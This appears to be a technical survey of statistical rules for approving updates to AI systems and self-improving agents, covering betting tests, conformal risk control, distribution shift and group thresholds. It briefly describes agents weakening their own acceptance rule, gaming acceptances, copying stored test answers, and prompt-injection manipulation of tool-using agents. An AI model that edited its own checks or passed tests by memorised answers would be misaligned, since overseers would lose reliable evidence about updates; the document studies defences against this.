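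The size of the bet affects which improvements are accepted. If each bet is half the wealth, the wealth tends to grow only if the update wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. An update that wins 60% is a real improvement, but its wealth tends to shrink. If each bet is one fifth of the wealth, the break-even point drops to 55%, and the same update would need roughly 150 disagreements for its wealth to reach 20. The error guarantee holds for either size, so developers can choose the bet to suit the improvements that seem likely, as long as they choose it before seeing the results.

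The two versions may very rarely disagree on a safety measure. Suppose the incumbent gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests, and an update prevents half of these and causes no new ones. The versions then disagree on one request in 200, so eight wins take about 1,600 requests on average. An update that leaves safety unchanged will usually fail, however many requests the developer tries, because the test requires evidence of improvement. To accept such updates, a developer has to allow a margin, as Feng and colleagues do.

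### Three guarantees

ZayxShawn's guarantee applies to each update separately. If an agent proposes 100 changes and none is an improvement, the test may still accept five on average. ZayxShawn acknowledges this but argues that the test is still much better than keeping every change that raised the score.

A guarantee over the whole run limits the probability of accepting even one bad update. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adopts this guarantee for edits to an agent's prompts, tools and other surrounding software, and counts every decision against a fixed error budget. The argument, which comes from earlier work on self-modifying systems, is that accepting an edit is an irreversible commitment. That is a little too strong when a developer can restore the old version, though restoring it doesn't undo the harm caused in the meantime. Whole-run rules can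 also be so strict that they block nearly all updates, as two did in experiments in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026).

Gao and colleagues prefer to limit the share of accepted updates that are bad, meaning that their true score is lower than the incumbent's by at least a chosen margin. They define the false evolution rate as the expected value of this share over the run, and count the share as zero if the run accepts nothing. With a limit of 30%, a run that accepts ten updates may include three bad ones on average.

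Their method, TRUST, also uses wealth and a threshold, but the threshold changes during the run. Suppose the limit is 30% and the run has 30 rounds. By default, each round gets an equal share of that limit, or 1%. Before the method has accepted any updates, it tests at an error rate of 1%, so the wealth has to reach 100. After four acceptances, it multiplies the share by five and tests at 5%, which lowers the threshold to 20.

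If the method has already accepted *R* updates and now accepts a bad one, the run will end with at least *R* + 1 acceptances, so the bad one adds at most 1/(*R* + 1) to the final share of accepted updates that are bad. The method permits an error rate of *R* + 1 times the round's slice. The factors of *R* + 1 cancel, so each round adds at most its own slice to the expected share. The slices sum to 30%, so the expected share is at most 30%.

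TRUST also lets a language model use the proposal and the history to give promising updates a larger share of the budget. The guarantee holds even if the model allocates the budget badly, because it sets each share before the test and can't exceed the total. A bad allocation only wastes budget that better updates could have used.

When every proposal is bad, a single acceptance makes the share 100%. The false evolution rate then equals the probability of accepting any update, and the guarantee is as strong as a whole-run guarantee at the same level. The guarantee loosens as acceptances accumulate, which causes problems for a safety floor. The share doesn't reflect the size of bad updates, so one that doubles the rate of harm counts the same as one that barely exceeds the margin. It also counts acceptances in the way that Feng and colleagues avoided. An agent could collect acceptances by switching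 between two equally good versions, which would lower the threshold for a worse version later.

A low false evolution rate also doesn't prevent bio-creep. Gao and colleagues compare each update with the incumbent and used a margin of 10 percentage points in their main experiments. Five updates that each lost 9 points would lose 45 points in total, while the false evolution rate stayed at zero. Their theory includes a lower bound on the overall gain, with a term for losses inside the margin. A developer can use this bound to estimate how large those losses might be, but it doesn't prevent them.

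Limiting the share of accepted updates that are bad makes sense for ordinary performance, where a later improvement can make up for an earlier mistake. A safety floor has to hold at all times, so it needs a guarantee that covers the whole run and a reference that doesn't drop when the current version gets worse.

### Reusing the test cases

The betting test assumes that a useless update wins no more than half of the disagreements. This is reasonable if the cases had no influence on the update, but not if the update has copied stored answers. If the incumbent fails eight of 40 cases and the update has those eight answers in its prompt, the update wins eight times in a row and passes, even if it is no better on any other case.

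Information usually leaks more slowly than this. Each acceptance or rejection reveals a little about the test set, and an agent that builds its next proposal on the last accepted version uses that information. ZayxShawn, who also reuses one small test set, acknowledges that the theorem covers each candidate on its own stream of results and leaves the effect of reuse to experiment. Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only on data collected after the manufacturer submits the update. In medicine, that means waiting for new patients and for a reliable diagnosis of each.

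Gao and colleagues reuse old cases but make the test stricter in proportion to the probability that the next case was already used in an earlier test. In their main experiments, this correction assumes that reuse makes a bad update look at most 2 percentage points better than it is. The guarantee depends on that assumption, and they don't know how to estimate the right correction from data. A developer who chose too small a correction could not rely on the guarantee.

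Another solution works regardless of how the agent used earlier results. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show that an agent may reuse one test set across any number of updates if all the models it could ever adopt belong to a family that has a limited VC dimension and that the developers fixed before they saw the test set. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost any set of answers, including accidental ones.

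If the model family's capacity is limited and the test set is large enough, then with high probability every model in the family has a measured error rate within some small amount *e* of its true error rate. This includes models chosen because they scored well on the test set. The agent accepts an update only if the measured error rate falls by at least 2*e* plus a chosen step τ, where the 2*e* allows for an error of up to *e* in measuring each version. If these bounds hold, every accepted update lowers the true error rate by at least τ. Wang and colleagues call this the Two-Gate rule because an update has to pass both the capacity limit and the test.

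The rule excludes bio-creep on the measure it tests, and it also limits the number of updates. If the current error rate is 20%, the best model in the family has an error rate of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most ten updates. The drawback is that the rule can require a very large test set. The measurement error *e* is roughly proportional to the square root of the family's capacity divided by the number of test cases. Leaving constants aside, a family with a capacity of 1,000 would need about 10 million cases to bring *e* down to one percentage point.

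Wang and colleagues also require that the agent be unable to weaken the acceptance rule, whatever that rule is. If the agent can edit the program that decides which edits to accept, it may treat a change that relaxes the test as an improvement. Someone has to keep that program fixed, enforce it from outside, or allow only edits to it that preserve the same limit on capacity. They don't claim to have solved the regress that this last option creates.

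### Approving a whole region of updates in advance

A developer can avoid testing each update by proving beforehand that a set of updates is safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this for changes to a model's weights. They look for a region around the current weights in which all weights meet a required level of performance on an earlier task. If later training ends outside the region, the developer moves the weights to the nearest point inside it. The proof holds whatever data or training method produced the update, so it would cover even a deliberate attempt to make the model worse.

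In its simplest form, the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. For example, a small filter might multiply two features of a request by two weights, add the results and refuse the request if the total exceeds 0.7. The box might limit the first weight to between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second to between −0.1 and 0.1. For a harmful request whose features both equal 1, the lowest possible total is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so every filter in the box refuses it. If retraining would raise the first weight to 1.3, the developer sets it to its upper limit of 1.1.

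For a real network, the method carries such ranges through the network layer by layer to obtain the worst possible output for each test case. It counts a case as a failure if any setting in the box might fail it. If the resulting failure rate is below the limit, the whole box is safe on the test cases. An optimisation procedure then makes the box as large as it can within the limit, because a larger box leaves more room for learning.

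Test cases are only a sample, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a safety allowance. With their general formula for bounded scores, certifying a harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 14,979 cases, even if no version in the box fails any of them. A single version needs only 299 cases without a failure, about one-fiftieth as many. But the 14,979 cases cover every later update inside the box, whereas testing 100 updates separately takes 75,700 under the equal split described earlier. The formula applies only if the developer certifies the box on cases that were not used to choose it.

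When the model has to preserve its performance on several tasks, the weights must stay where all the boxes overlap. If one task allows a weight to range from 0.9 to 1.1 and another from 1.05 to 1.3, only the range from 1.05 to 1.1 remains. As tasks accumulate, the range left for learning can shrink but not grow, unless the developer keeps some old data and computes a new box for all the tasks together.

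A safe box can also be too restrictive for the system to learn a new task. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a network confined to its box reached only 20% accuracy on the next task. When the researchers used sample data from that task to decide which weights should have room to move, average accuracy rose to 73%, though results varied widely between runs. The developer therefore benefits from knowing roughly what the system will have to learn, much as a manufacturer has to list its planned updates for the FDA.

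The ranges also become too pessimistic as networks get deeper, because every layer adds uncertainty, and the early layers may end up practically frozen. For their tests on hate speech and on reviews in several languages, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took fixed text representations from large language models and certified only a final layer on top. The resulting guarantees were useful, but they cover far less than would be needed to certify a chatbot whose weights can all change. The method also does not cover agents that learn through prompts, memory or tools.

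### When the population changes

The arguments so far assume that future cases come from the same population as current ones. Feng and colleagues tested their error budget without this assumption. The budget still controlled errors if every version's performance rose and fell together, so that better versions stayed better. Problems arose when the ranking of versions kept changing. They simulated proposals that were always worse on average than the approved version but looked better at certain moments. The policy accepted some of them, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for a system that never changed.

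A fixed model can also get worse as the patient population changes, so Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, looks for a policy that adapts to the amount of change. Feng assumes that the population changes by a limited amount from one period to the next, so that no candidate model's average loss rises by more than a known number *V* above its recent level. Feng also assumes that the system can abstain, for example by leaving a case to a doctor, at a known penalty.

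Feng's method runs several approval strategies side by side. They range from always abstaining to approving every update at once, with statistical tests of varying strictness in between. After each period, the method shifts weight towards the strategies that had smaller losses. If one strategy loses 0.1 per period and another 0.3, then at the learning rate Feng typically used in the simulations, the better one has 58% of the weight after one period and 96% after ten. Because abstaining is always among the strategies, Feng can prove that the average loss over the whole run stays below the loss from abstaining plus a margin.

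In one simulation, the population changed every time a standard statistical test approved a new model, so the model immediately did worse than abstaining. Repeated testing performed badly there, while a strategy designed for hostile conditions did well. When the population was stable, repeated testing did better than that strategy. Feng's method, which chooses among twelve strategies, matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in all four simulations.

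Results on real data were less dramatic. Feng used ten years of records from intensive care units in Boston to predict which patients would die in hospital. An unchanged model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every retrained model without a test gave the lowest average loss, about 0.075, while repeated testing and Feng's method both stayed around 0.08. The hospital data understate the change because the curators had shifted the dates to protect patients' privacy. On Yelp reviews with exact dates, an unchanged model's average error in predicting star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated testing did best, with Feng's method close behind. These two cases show that locking a model can make it less accurate, but they provide little evidence about protection against sudden change, since neither contained much of it.

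Feng's guarantee is also weaker than a safety floor because it limits only the average loss over the whole run, so several good months can offset a very bad one. In the simulations, the margin was 60% of the loss assigned to abstaining, which allows an average loss well above that of a system that always abstains. Abstaining may also cause serious problems, for instance if a hospital has no specialist to take the case. The method also needs correct labels from the current population in every period. Such labels may be missing after a move to an entirely new population, so guarantees for that case require other methods.

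The limit *V* is an assumption about the future, and a system that keeps learning can cause the population to change. Doctors may start to trust a program and treat patients differently, and users may change their requests once they learn what a chatbot refuses. Feng's analysis permits such reactions as long as they stay within *V*. Sengupta considers agents that produce their own training data, tests and tools. Theorems that assume an independent source of data cannot certify these agents, although the agents may still behave well. Sengupta cites a result that repeated retraining stabilizes if the data respond weakly enough to each change in the model. To rely on this result, a developer would have to measure how strongly users react to each update.

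## Theory of carrying a threshold to another population or task

Feng's method follows a population that changes from period to period, and it needs correct labels in every period. A developer who takes a finished system to another country or hospital faces the whole change at once, often without any labels from the new place. Whether the old threshold still works depends on which quantity the developer set a floor for and on what has changed, which may be the mix of cases, the scores the system gives to similar cases, or the definition of harm.

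### How common the harm is

Suppose a filter has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On one service 10% of requests are dangerous, and on another 1% are. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests on each service.

| | 10% dangerous | 1% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 90 | 9 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 90 | 99 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 50% | 8% |
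| Share of dangerous requests missed | 10% | 10% |

The same filter runs on both services, so both meet a minimum sensitivity, but only the first meets a rule that at least half of all refusals must be correct. A cap on missed dangerous requests per 1,000 requests becomes easier to meet as dangerous requests get rarer. If a developer moves the filter from the second service to the first, misses per 1,000 requests rise tenfold.

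A filter can meet a cap on the overall rate without blocking anything. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a filter that lets everything through meets a cap of 1%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents that read text written by attackers. The overall rate of successful manipulation equals the share of cases under attack multiplied by the success rate in those cases. In the paper's benchmarks, attackers target roughly 85% to 94% of cases, so the two rates are close, but attacks would be much rarer in ordinary use. The paper shows that a developer who calibrates only on attacked cases gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

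Sensitivity stays the same when dangerous cases become more or less common, but it can change when those cases look different. Fibresolve's results, for example, were much weaker for patients with well-preserved lung capacity.

### Choosing an operating point from labelled cases

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing an operating point so that the expected harm on the next case stays below a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced it for any model whose outputs depend on an adjustable cut-off. The developer needs calibration data, a limit α, and a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, such as 1 for a dangerous request that gets through and 0 for one that the filter refuses. With *n* calibration cases, the developer makes the cut-off stricter until

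(sum of the losses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 dangerous requests and a limit of 1%, this rule allows up to nine misses, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%. The developer picks the most permissive cut-off that misses at most nine. With 99 requests, the cut-off can't miss any. With fewer than 99, the added 1 alone exceeds the limit, so the developer can meet it only by refusing every request.

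The added 1 counts the next request as a miss, because the developer can't yet know its outcome. If all 1,000 requests, including the new one, are in random order, a cut-off chosen from all of them to miss at most ten would have at most a 1% chance of missing the new one. Assuming that the new request is a miss makes the developer's cut-off at least as strict as that one, and a stricter cut-off never misses more, so the 1% limit still holds.

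The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from one population are exchangeable. Cases from last year and this year may not be, and cases from two countries whose users ask for different things are not.

The loss also must not rise as the cut-off gets stricter. A loss that counts only misses meets this condition, but one that also counts over-refusals can rise, because a stricter filter refuses more harmless requests. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its worst possible value. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, restore the guarantee with an allowance for choosing among several cut-offs. For 100 possible cut-offs, the allowance is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration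 cases and 1.8 points with 10,000. Both are larger than a 1% limit, so a developer with a limit that strict does better to apply it to misses alone and track over-refusals separately.

The model has to stay fixed too, because the same requests get different scores after an update. If the labels describe the requests ("dangerous" or "harmless"), the developer can run the old requests through the new version and choose a new cut-off with little work, as long as the new version hasn't learned from them. If the labels instead describe the system's answers, somebody has to judge the new answers.

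### An average or a stated probability

In the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the expected loss is an average over both the new case and the calibration data, so a developer with unlucky calibration data can choose a threshold whose true loss is above the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so some splits were above the limit and others below it. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) report that in a simple case with 500 calibration cases and a limit of 10%, there is a 48% chance that the true error rate of the chosen threshold exceeds 10%. The excess is usually small,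 but a threshold this likely to exceed its limit is a poor basis for a safety floor.

Other methods keep the true failure rate within the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the draw of the calibration data. They calculate the highest true rate reasonably compatible with the observed failures and require it to be below the limit. With 1,000 dangerous requests and a limit of 5%, conformal risk control allows 49 misses, while a method with 95% confidence allows 38. With a limit of 1%, conformal risk control needs at least 99 cases, while a method with 95% confidence needs at least 299, the number calculated earlier for a single clean test.

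*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied such a method to an image classifier that can leave doubtful images to a person. Because the experiment compared 315 rules (combinations of score, cut-off and sample size), each rule got 1/315 of the permitted 5% chance of error. With 1,000 calibration images and an error limit of 5%, one score based on the classifier's own uncertainty let it answer 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. With 250 images, two of the five scores couldn't support any cut-off at that limit. The stronger guarantee therefore makes thresholds more cautious and sometimes leaves no usable threshold.

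Some systems combine the two approaches. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI-written medical summaries, limits invented statements with conformal risk control. To limit omitted facts, it has to tune two settings together. The simple rule doesn't apply in that case, so it uses a sequence of statistical tests instead.

Developers of a system in use will want to update the threshold as labelled cases come in. Hultberg and colleagues prove that if this continues forever under the usual corrections, the threshold's true rate will almost surely exceed the limit infinitely many times. Their own correction keeps the true rate within the limit at every sample size at once with a stated probability, much as the betting test in the previous section allows checking after every case. However, it needs more data to give a useful threshold. They leave updates to the model itself to future work, so the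 guarantee doesn't yet cover continual learning.

### How much harm a new population can add

If a developer keeps the old threshold in a new population, the expected harm there is at most

α + TV(old, new),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two populations. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. If 10% of the old requests and 30% of the new ones concern chemistry, for example, the distance is at least 0.2. Identical populations have a distance of 0, and populations with no cases in common have a distance of 1.

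The distance is also the smallest share of cases that one would have to replace to turn one population into the other, which makes the bound easy to understand. With a distance of 0.2, one replaces 20 of every 100 cases. In the worst case, the system handled all 20 of the old cases safely and causes harm in all 20 of the new ones. Five harms per 100 cases then become 25. **A limit of 5% and a distance of 0.2 together guarantee only 25%.**

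The true rate may be far lower than the bound. When Rahman and colleagues added increasing noise to a detector, a fixed threshold did not exceed its 2% limit until the distance reached about 0.41, where the bound was 43%. A developer who knows that the distance is at most 0.03 can guarantee a rate of at most 5% in the new population by calibrating to a limit of 2%. At a distance of 0.2, no calibration limit is strict enough to guarantee 5%.

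Developers rarely know the distance, which is the larger difficulty. It depends on the correct labels as well as the cases, so two populations can send identical requests and still be far apart if they differ in which requests are dangerous. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), estimating the distance is impractical without the probability densities of both populations. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, object that it also doesn't capture how the gap changes from one limit to another. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one population's scores would have to move to match the other's, and train models to reduce it. This helps a developer who can still retrain the model, but it doesn't make a threshold already in use valid for a new population.

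The bound usually gives no guarantee when a threshold is carried to another task. A filter for malware requests and a filter for self-harm requests may have no dangerous cases in common, so the distance is at or near 1 and the bound allows any harm rate. The new task may also define harm differently, in which case a 5% limit on harm in the first task doesn't limit harm in the second. The FDA likewise requires a new application when a device takes on a task outside its plan.

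### Reweighting the old cases

If the mix of cases is all that has changed, a developer may be able to correct for it without new labels. Suppose a filter, at its current cut-off, misses 2% of dangerous requests in English and 12% of those in Polish. On the old service, where the calibration data show that 90% of dangerous requests are in English and 10% in Polish, its overall miss rate is 3%. On a new service where they are split evenly, the rate rises to 7%.

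The developer can work out the 7% by weighting each old case by its likelihood ratio, which is its frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. An English request gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a Polish request gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The developer then makes the cut-off stricter until the weighted harm rate, with a correction for the next case, is below the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the limit holds on average in the new population if the weights are right.

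The proof assumes that a given request has the same correct label in both populations, which is called covariate shift. Xu and colleagues consider broader changes that are more common in practice. The old data must also include every kind of case found in the new population, because no weight can make up for Ukrainian requests that the developer never collected.

Developers can estimate the weights from unlabelled requests by training a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. But any error in the weights carries over to the estimated harm rate. Aldirawi and colleagues show that if the weights are off by 0.1 on average, the estimate can be off by as much as 10 percentage points, which could easily be larger than the harm rate itself.

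Reweighting also requires more data, because the result depends mostly on a few heavily weighted cases. In the bound by Aldirawi and colleagues, the statistical error is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of cases. For the same error, a largest weight of 5 therefore requires 25 times as many cases as a largest weight of 1.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) offers a version for developers who don't know the likelihood ratios. The developer gives more weight to past cases that are recent or similar to the new one. The guarantee still includes a total variation term, but well-chosen weights make it smaller. In one of the paper's experiments, a case loses 1% of its weight with every step into the past. These weights add up to less than 99 however long the developer collects data, so the method never has the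 equivalent of the 99 full cases that a 1% limit requires. Discounting old data faster keeps the threshold more current but reduces the effective sample size, which makes strict limits harder to support.

### Separate thresholds for groups

A group can exceed the limit even when the average is below it. Rahman and colleagues study the fields that an agent fills in when it uses a tool, such as the text of an email and its recipient. Untrusted text may reasonably influence the body of an email but should never change who receives it. Recipients, payment accounts and similar "target" fields make up about 12% of all fields. If every violation falls on these fields, an average violation rate of 1% across all fields means a rate of about 8% (1%/0.12) among target fields.

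A limit of α on the average guarantees only α/*p* for a group that makes up a share *p* of the cases. A developer who sees only the average would have to lower the overall limit from 1% to 0.12% to guarantee 1% for the target fields, and the system would then block much more than necessary. Rahman and colleagues prove that no other use of the average avoids this, because two populations can have identical averages and scores but violations in different groups.

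Their solution is to give each kind of field its own threshold and limit. This also protects against distribution shift that only changes the mix of groups. If the miss rate is below 5% for English and below 5% for Polish, it is below 5% for any mixture of the two, and the developer doesn't need likelihood ratios. A change within a group, such as a new style of attack in Polish, can still push that group over its limit.

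Each group needs enough calibration data of its own: at least 99 cases to guarantee a 1% limit on average, and 299 to guarantee it with 95% confidence. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 fields containing passwords or other credentials in any calibration set. The strictest limit they could support for credentials alone averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They pooled credentials with other high-risk fields, which made a 1% limit possible for the pool as a whole, but the rate for credentials could still exceed 1%.

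The number of test cases needed grows quickly when groups are defined by several attributes at once. Five languages, four age bands and two sexes make 40 groups, which need 11,960 failure-free test cases at 299 each. If all 40 limits must hold together with 95% confidence, splitting the 5% chance of error equally among the groups raises the requirement to 666 per group, or 26,640 in total. This approach also requires naming the groups in advance, and any group left out gets only the average guarantee.

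Stricter protection for rare groups also reduces usefulness. In replayed agent runs where the system rejected every flagged action, agents with separate thresholds completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 35.1% for agents without a defence.

### Adjusting the cut-off during use

A developer who learns the outcome of each case soon afterwards can let the cut-off move. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a method by Gibbs and Candès that does this. For a filter that refuses requests above the cut-off, the rule is

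new cut-off = old cut-off + step × (limit − loss).

With a step of 0.01 and a limit of 5%, each harmful miss lowers the cut-off by 0.0095 and every other case raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there is one harmful miss for every 19 other cases, a harm rate of 5%.

The method assumes nothing about how the population changes, but its guarantee covers only the long-run average harm rate. If the cut-off stays strictly between 0 and 1, the average harm rate after *T* cases can differ from the limit by at most 1/(step × *T*). With a step of 0.01, that is 10 percentage points after 1,000 cases and one point after 10,000, so with a 5% limit the rate over the first 1,000 cases could be 15%. A larger step narrows the gap sooner but makes the cut-off fluctuate more. As with Feng's guarantee, a long safe stretch can also offset a short, very harmful one.

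The other problem is that a system that abstains on a case often gets no feedback on what would have happened if it had answered. Kotte proves that under arbitrary shift, a method that gets outcomes only for the cases it answers cannot guarantee, with a stated probability, a limit on harm among those cases unless it never answers. A guarantee requires labels for the abstentions too, for instance from people who review a sample of refused requests. In Kotte's tests, the moving cut-off worked under gradual drift but mostly failed when the system moved to a different dataset.

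### Labelling new cases

The most reliable repair is recalibration, which means collecting labelled cases from the new population and choosing the threshold again. Hospitals do this when they reset a program's cut-off for their own patients. The total variation term disappears because the calibration data and the future cases now come from the same population. The developer does not need likelihood ratios or any assumption about what changed.

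Finding enough relevant cases is difficult. To collect 299 dangerous requests on a service where 1% of requests are dangerous, people have to label about 29,900 requests. A developer can shorten the search by labelling mainly suspicious requests, but the sample then differs from the population and needs reweighting. The guarantee also no longer holds if the population changes again.

A new threshold can't make a weak model good. Suppose a system gives wrong answers in 24 of 100 cases, as one large model in Kotte's study did when it picked out names in text, and the limit is 10% among the cases it answers. Even if it abstained only on cases it would get wrong, it would have to skip 15.6 of them, leaving 8.4 errors in 84.4 answers. A system with error rate μ and an error limit of α has to abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases. A developer can calculate this from a modest labelled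 sample before moving the system to a new population or task, and the result will sometimes show that the system isn't worth moving.

### One common floor or local floors

All these methods take the limit as given, and they work equally well whether every place has the same limit or each has its own. Choosing between a common limit and local ones is therefore a question of fairness that can't be settled with the theorems.

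The argument for a common floor is that people deserve the same protection wherever they live and whatever language they speak. Meeting that floor usually requires local operating points. With one cut-off for everyone, the filter in the earlier example missed 2% of dangerous requests in English and 12% in Polish, so equal protection calls for a stricter cut-off in Polish. A harmless request with a score of 0.6 might then be answered in English and refused in Polish, which one could object is unequal. But a single cut-off is less equal if a score of 0.6 goes with more danger in Polish than in English.

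A more serious objection is that a common floor can lead to very unequal service. Suppose the limit is 5% errors among answered cases, and the system's error rate is 8% for one group and 24% for another. By Kotte's formula, to meet the limit for both groups, the system has to abstain on at least 3% of cases in the first group and 20% in the second.

Supporters of local floors point out that the same error has different consequences in different places. In a town without a specialist, a screening program that catches 80% of cases may be much better than no screening, but every false alarm may mean a day's journey for the patient. A city hospital with specialists on site can reasonably require 95%. The people affected by both the missed cases and the false alarms have a good claim to decide how to balance them.

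However, they may not be choosing freely. A poor clinic may accept 80% because the developer offers nothing better. The product's weakness then becomes the local standard, and the developer has one less reason to collect the data that would fix it.

People who want a common floor still have to decide what should be equal. For example, two clinics might each screen 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill at the first and 10 at the second. A floor of 90% sensitivity gives every ill patient the same chance of detection, though the first clinic misses ten patients and the second misses one. A cap of five missed patients per 1,000 screened allows both clinics the same number of misses, but it requires a sensitivity of 95% at the first and only 50% at the second. The sensitivity floor is fairer to someone who is ill.

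The best reason to set different floors is that errors do more harm to people in some populations or tasks than in others. Rahman and colleagues apply this reasoning when they set tighter limits for recipients and credentials than for ordinary text. Poorer model performance for a group is a bad reason to lower its floor, because the people the developer has served worst would then get the least protection. This favours a common minimum sensitivity that each site may raise, with exceptions only where the realistic alternative is no service.

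Small sites will struggle to show that they meet any such minimum. To demonstrate a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a clinic needs results from at least 59 ill patients, with none missed by the system. If 1% of its patients are ill, it would have to test about 5,900 patients to find that many. Several small clinics could pool their results, but the pooled figure is again an average, and the sensitivity at any one clinic may be well below it.

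## Experiments with acceptance rules in self-improving agents

An AI agent that edits its own instructions can go through 30 updates in a single experiment, so researchers can apply an acceptance rule many times and count its mistakes. A clinic, by contrast, may need years to see enough patients to test one update.

Most of these experiments have the same design. The underlying language model stays fixed, and only the harness changes, which is the software around the model (its prompts, tools, memory and workflow). A proposer, often another language model, suggests an edit. The acceptance rule compares the edited agent with the current one on a small set of tasks and keeps one of them as the basis for the next proposal. The researchers then audit the decisions on tasks that the rule never used. An accepted edit that doesn't improve performance on the audit tasks counts as a false acceptance.

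### One real improvement among many useless ones

ZayxShawn tested PACE, the betting rule described earlier, on small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The agents could edit only their system prompts, and the main task was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. PACE used the same 40 problems in every round, and the audit used 120 others. The comparison was a "greedy" rule that kept any edit that raised the score on the 40 problems.

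In the first set-up, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would bring one large, known improvement. Over five runs, the greedy rule accepted an average of three or more edits per run, of which 42% were false for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% for the 3-billion-parameter one. PACE accepted only the correct edit in each run. The smaller model gained about 57 percentage points in accuracy under either rule. The larger model gained 74 points with PACE and 54 with the greedy rule, but the greedy results varied so much that five runs can't establish a difference. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE, so this experiment is stronger evidence for using a statistical test than for using one based on betting.

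The second set-up had no planted fault and no large improvement to find. The agents chose their answers partly at random, which made their scores fluctuate. In three runs per model, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the audit classed 72% to 100% of them as false. PACE accepted two edits across all nine runs, and both were apparently false. Results were similar on a second set of maths problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

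Many of these false acceptances were useless rather than harmful. The largest model accepted about 13 false edits per run and ended with the same accuracy it started with, while the smallest lost 4.9 points. The audit is also imprecise. If two versions disagree on a tenth of the 120 problems, the measured difference has a standard error of about three points, so a real gain of one or two points will often look like no gain.

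PACE's caution makes it miss some real improvements. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them and the greedy rule recovered all 18, although 17% of the greedy rule's acceptances were false. PACE accepts an edit only if it wins on at least eight of the 40 problems, so it will rarely accept a true gain of five points, which amounts to about two extra correct answers.

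### A limit for the whole run

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. Its rule limits the total risk of falsely accepting a rewrite over the whole run, so each further test is allowed a smaller share of that risk.

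The researchers first tested the Statistical Gödel Machine on a numerical problem, choosing how finely to divide a curve when calculating the area under it. They had worked out every possible result beforehand, so they knew without an audit which updates were real improvements. A simple rule that kept any update with a better score on eight test cases accepted at least one harmful update in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none and reached a final success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the simple rule, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test for each update also made no errors and used slightly fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine. When the researchers required more accurate calculations, even the simple rule made no errors, so the additional testing brought no benefit.

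In a second simulation, the whole-run limit reduced the share of runs with any false acceptance to below 0.2%, from about 4% when each update had its own 5% test. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of updates with no effect. When the available improvements were small, it accepted 0.32 of them per run, compared with 1.30 for the separate tests. An improvement of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 had a 29% chance of passing at the ordinary 5% level, but less than a 5% chance at the level allowed for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test limited to 512 observations could have raised the chance at that stricter level above 15%. A better test would therefore help, but a developer who wants to keep a strict whole-run limit and still accept small improvements has to collect more data.

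Wu and colleagues also ran the rule on a real image classifier, this time updating the weights. The first update raised accuracy by 12 points in a test on 25,000 randomly drawn images, and the rule accepted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher during development, so a greedy rule would have kept it. In the confirmation test, only the updated model was right on 401 images and only the previous model was right on 405, so the rule rejected the update. They acknowledge that two decisions can't establish an error rate. They now describe their earlier and longer learning runs as exploratory, partly because the published statistics don't support some of the acceptances.

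### Five rules on the same tasks

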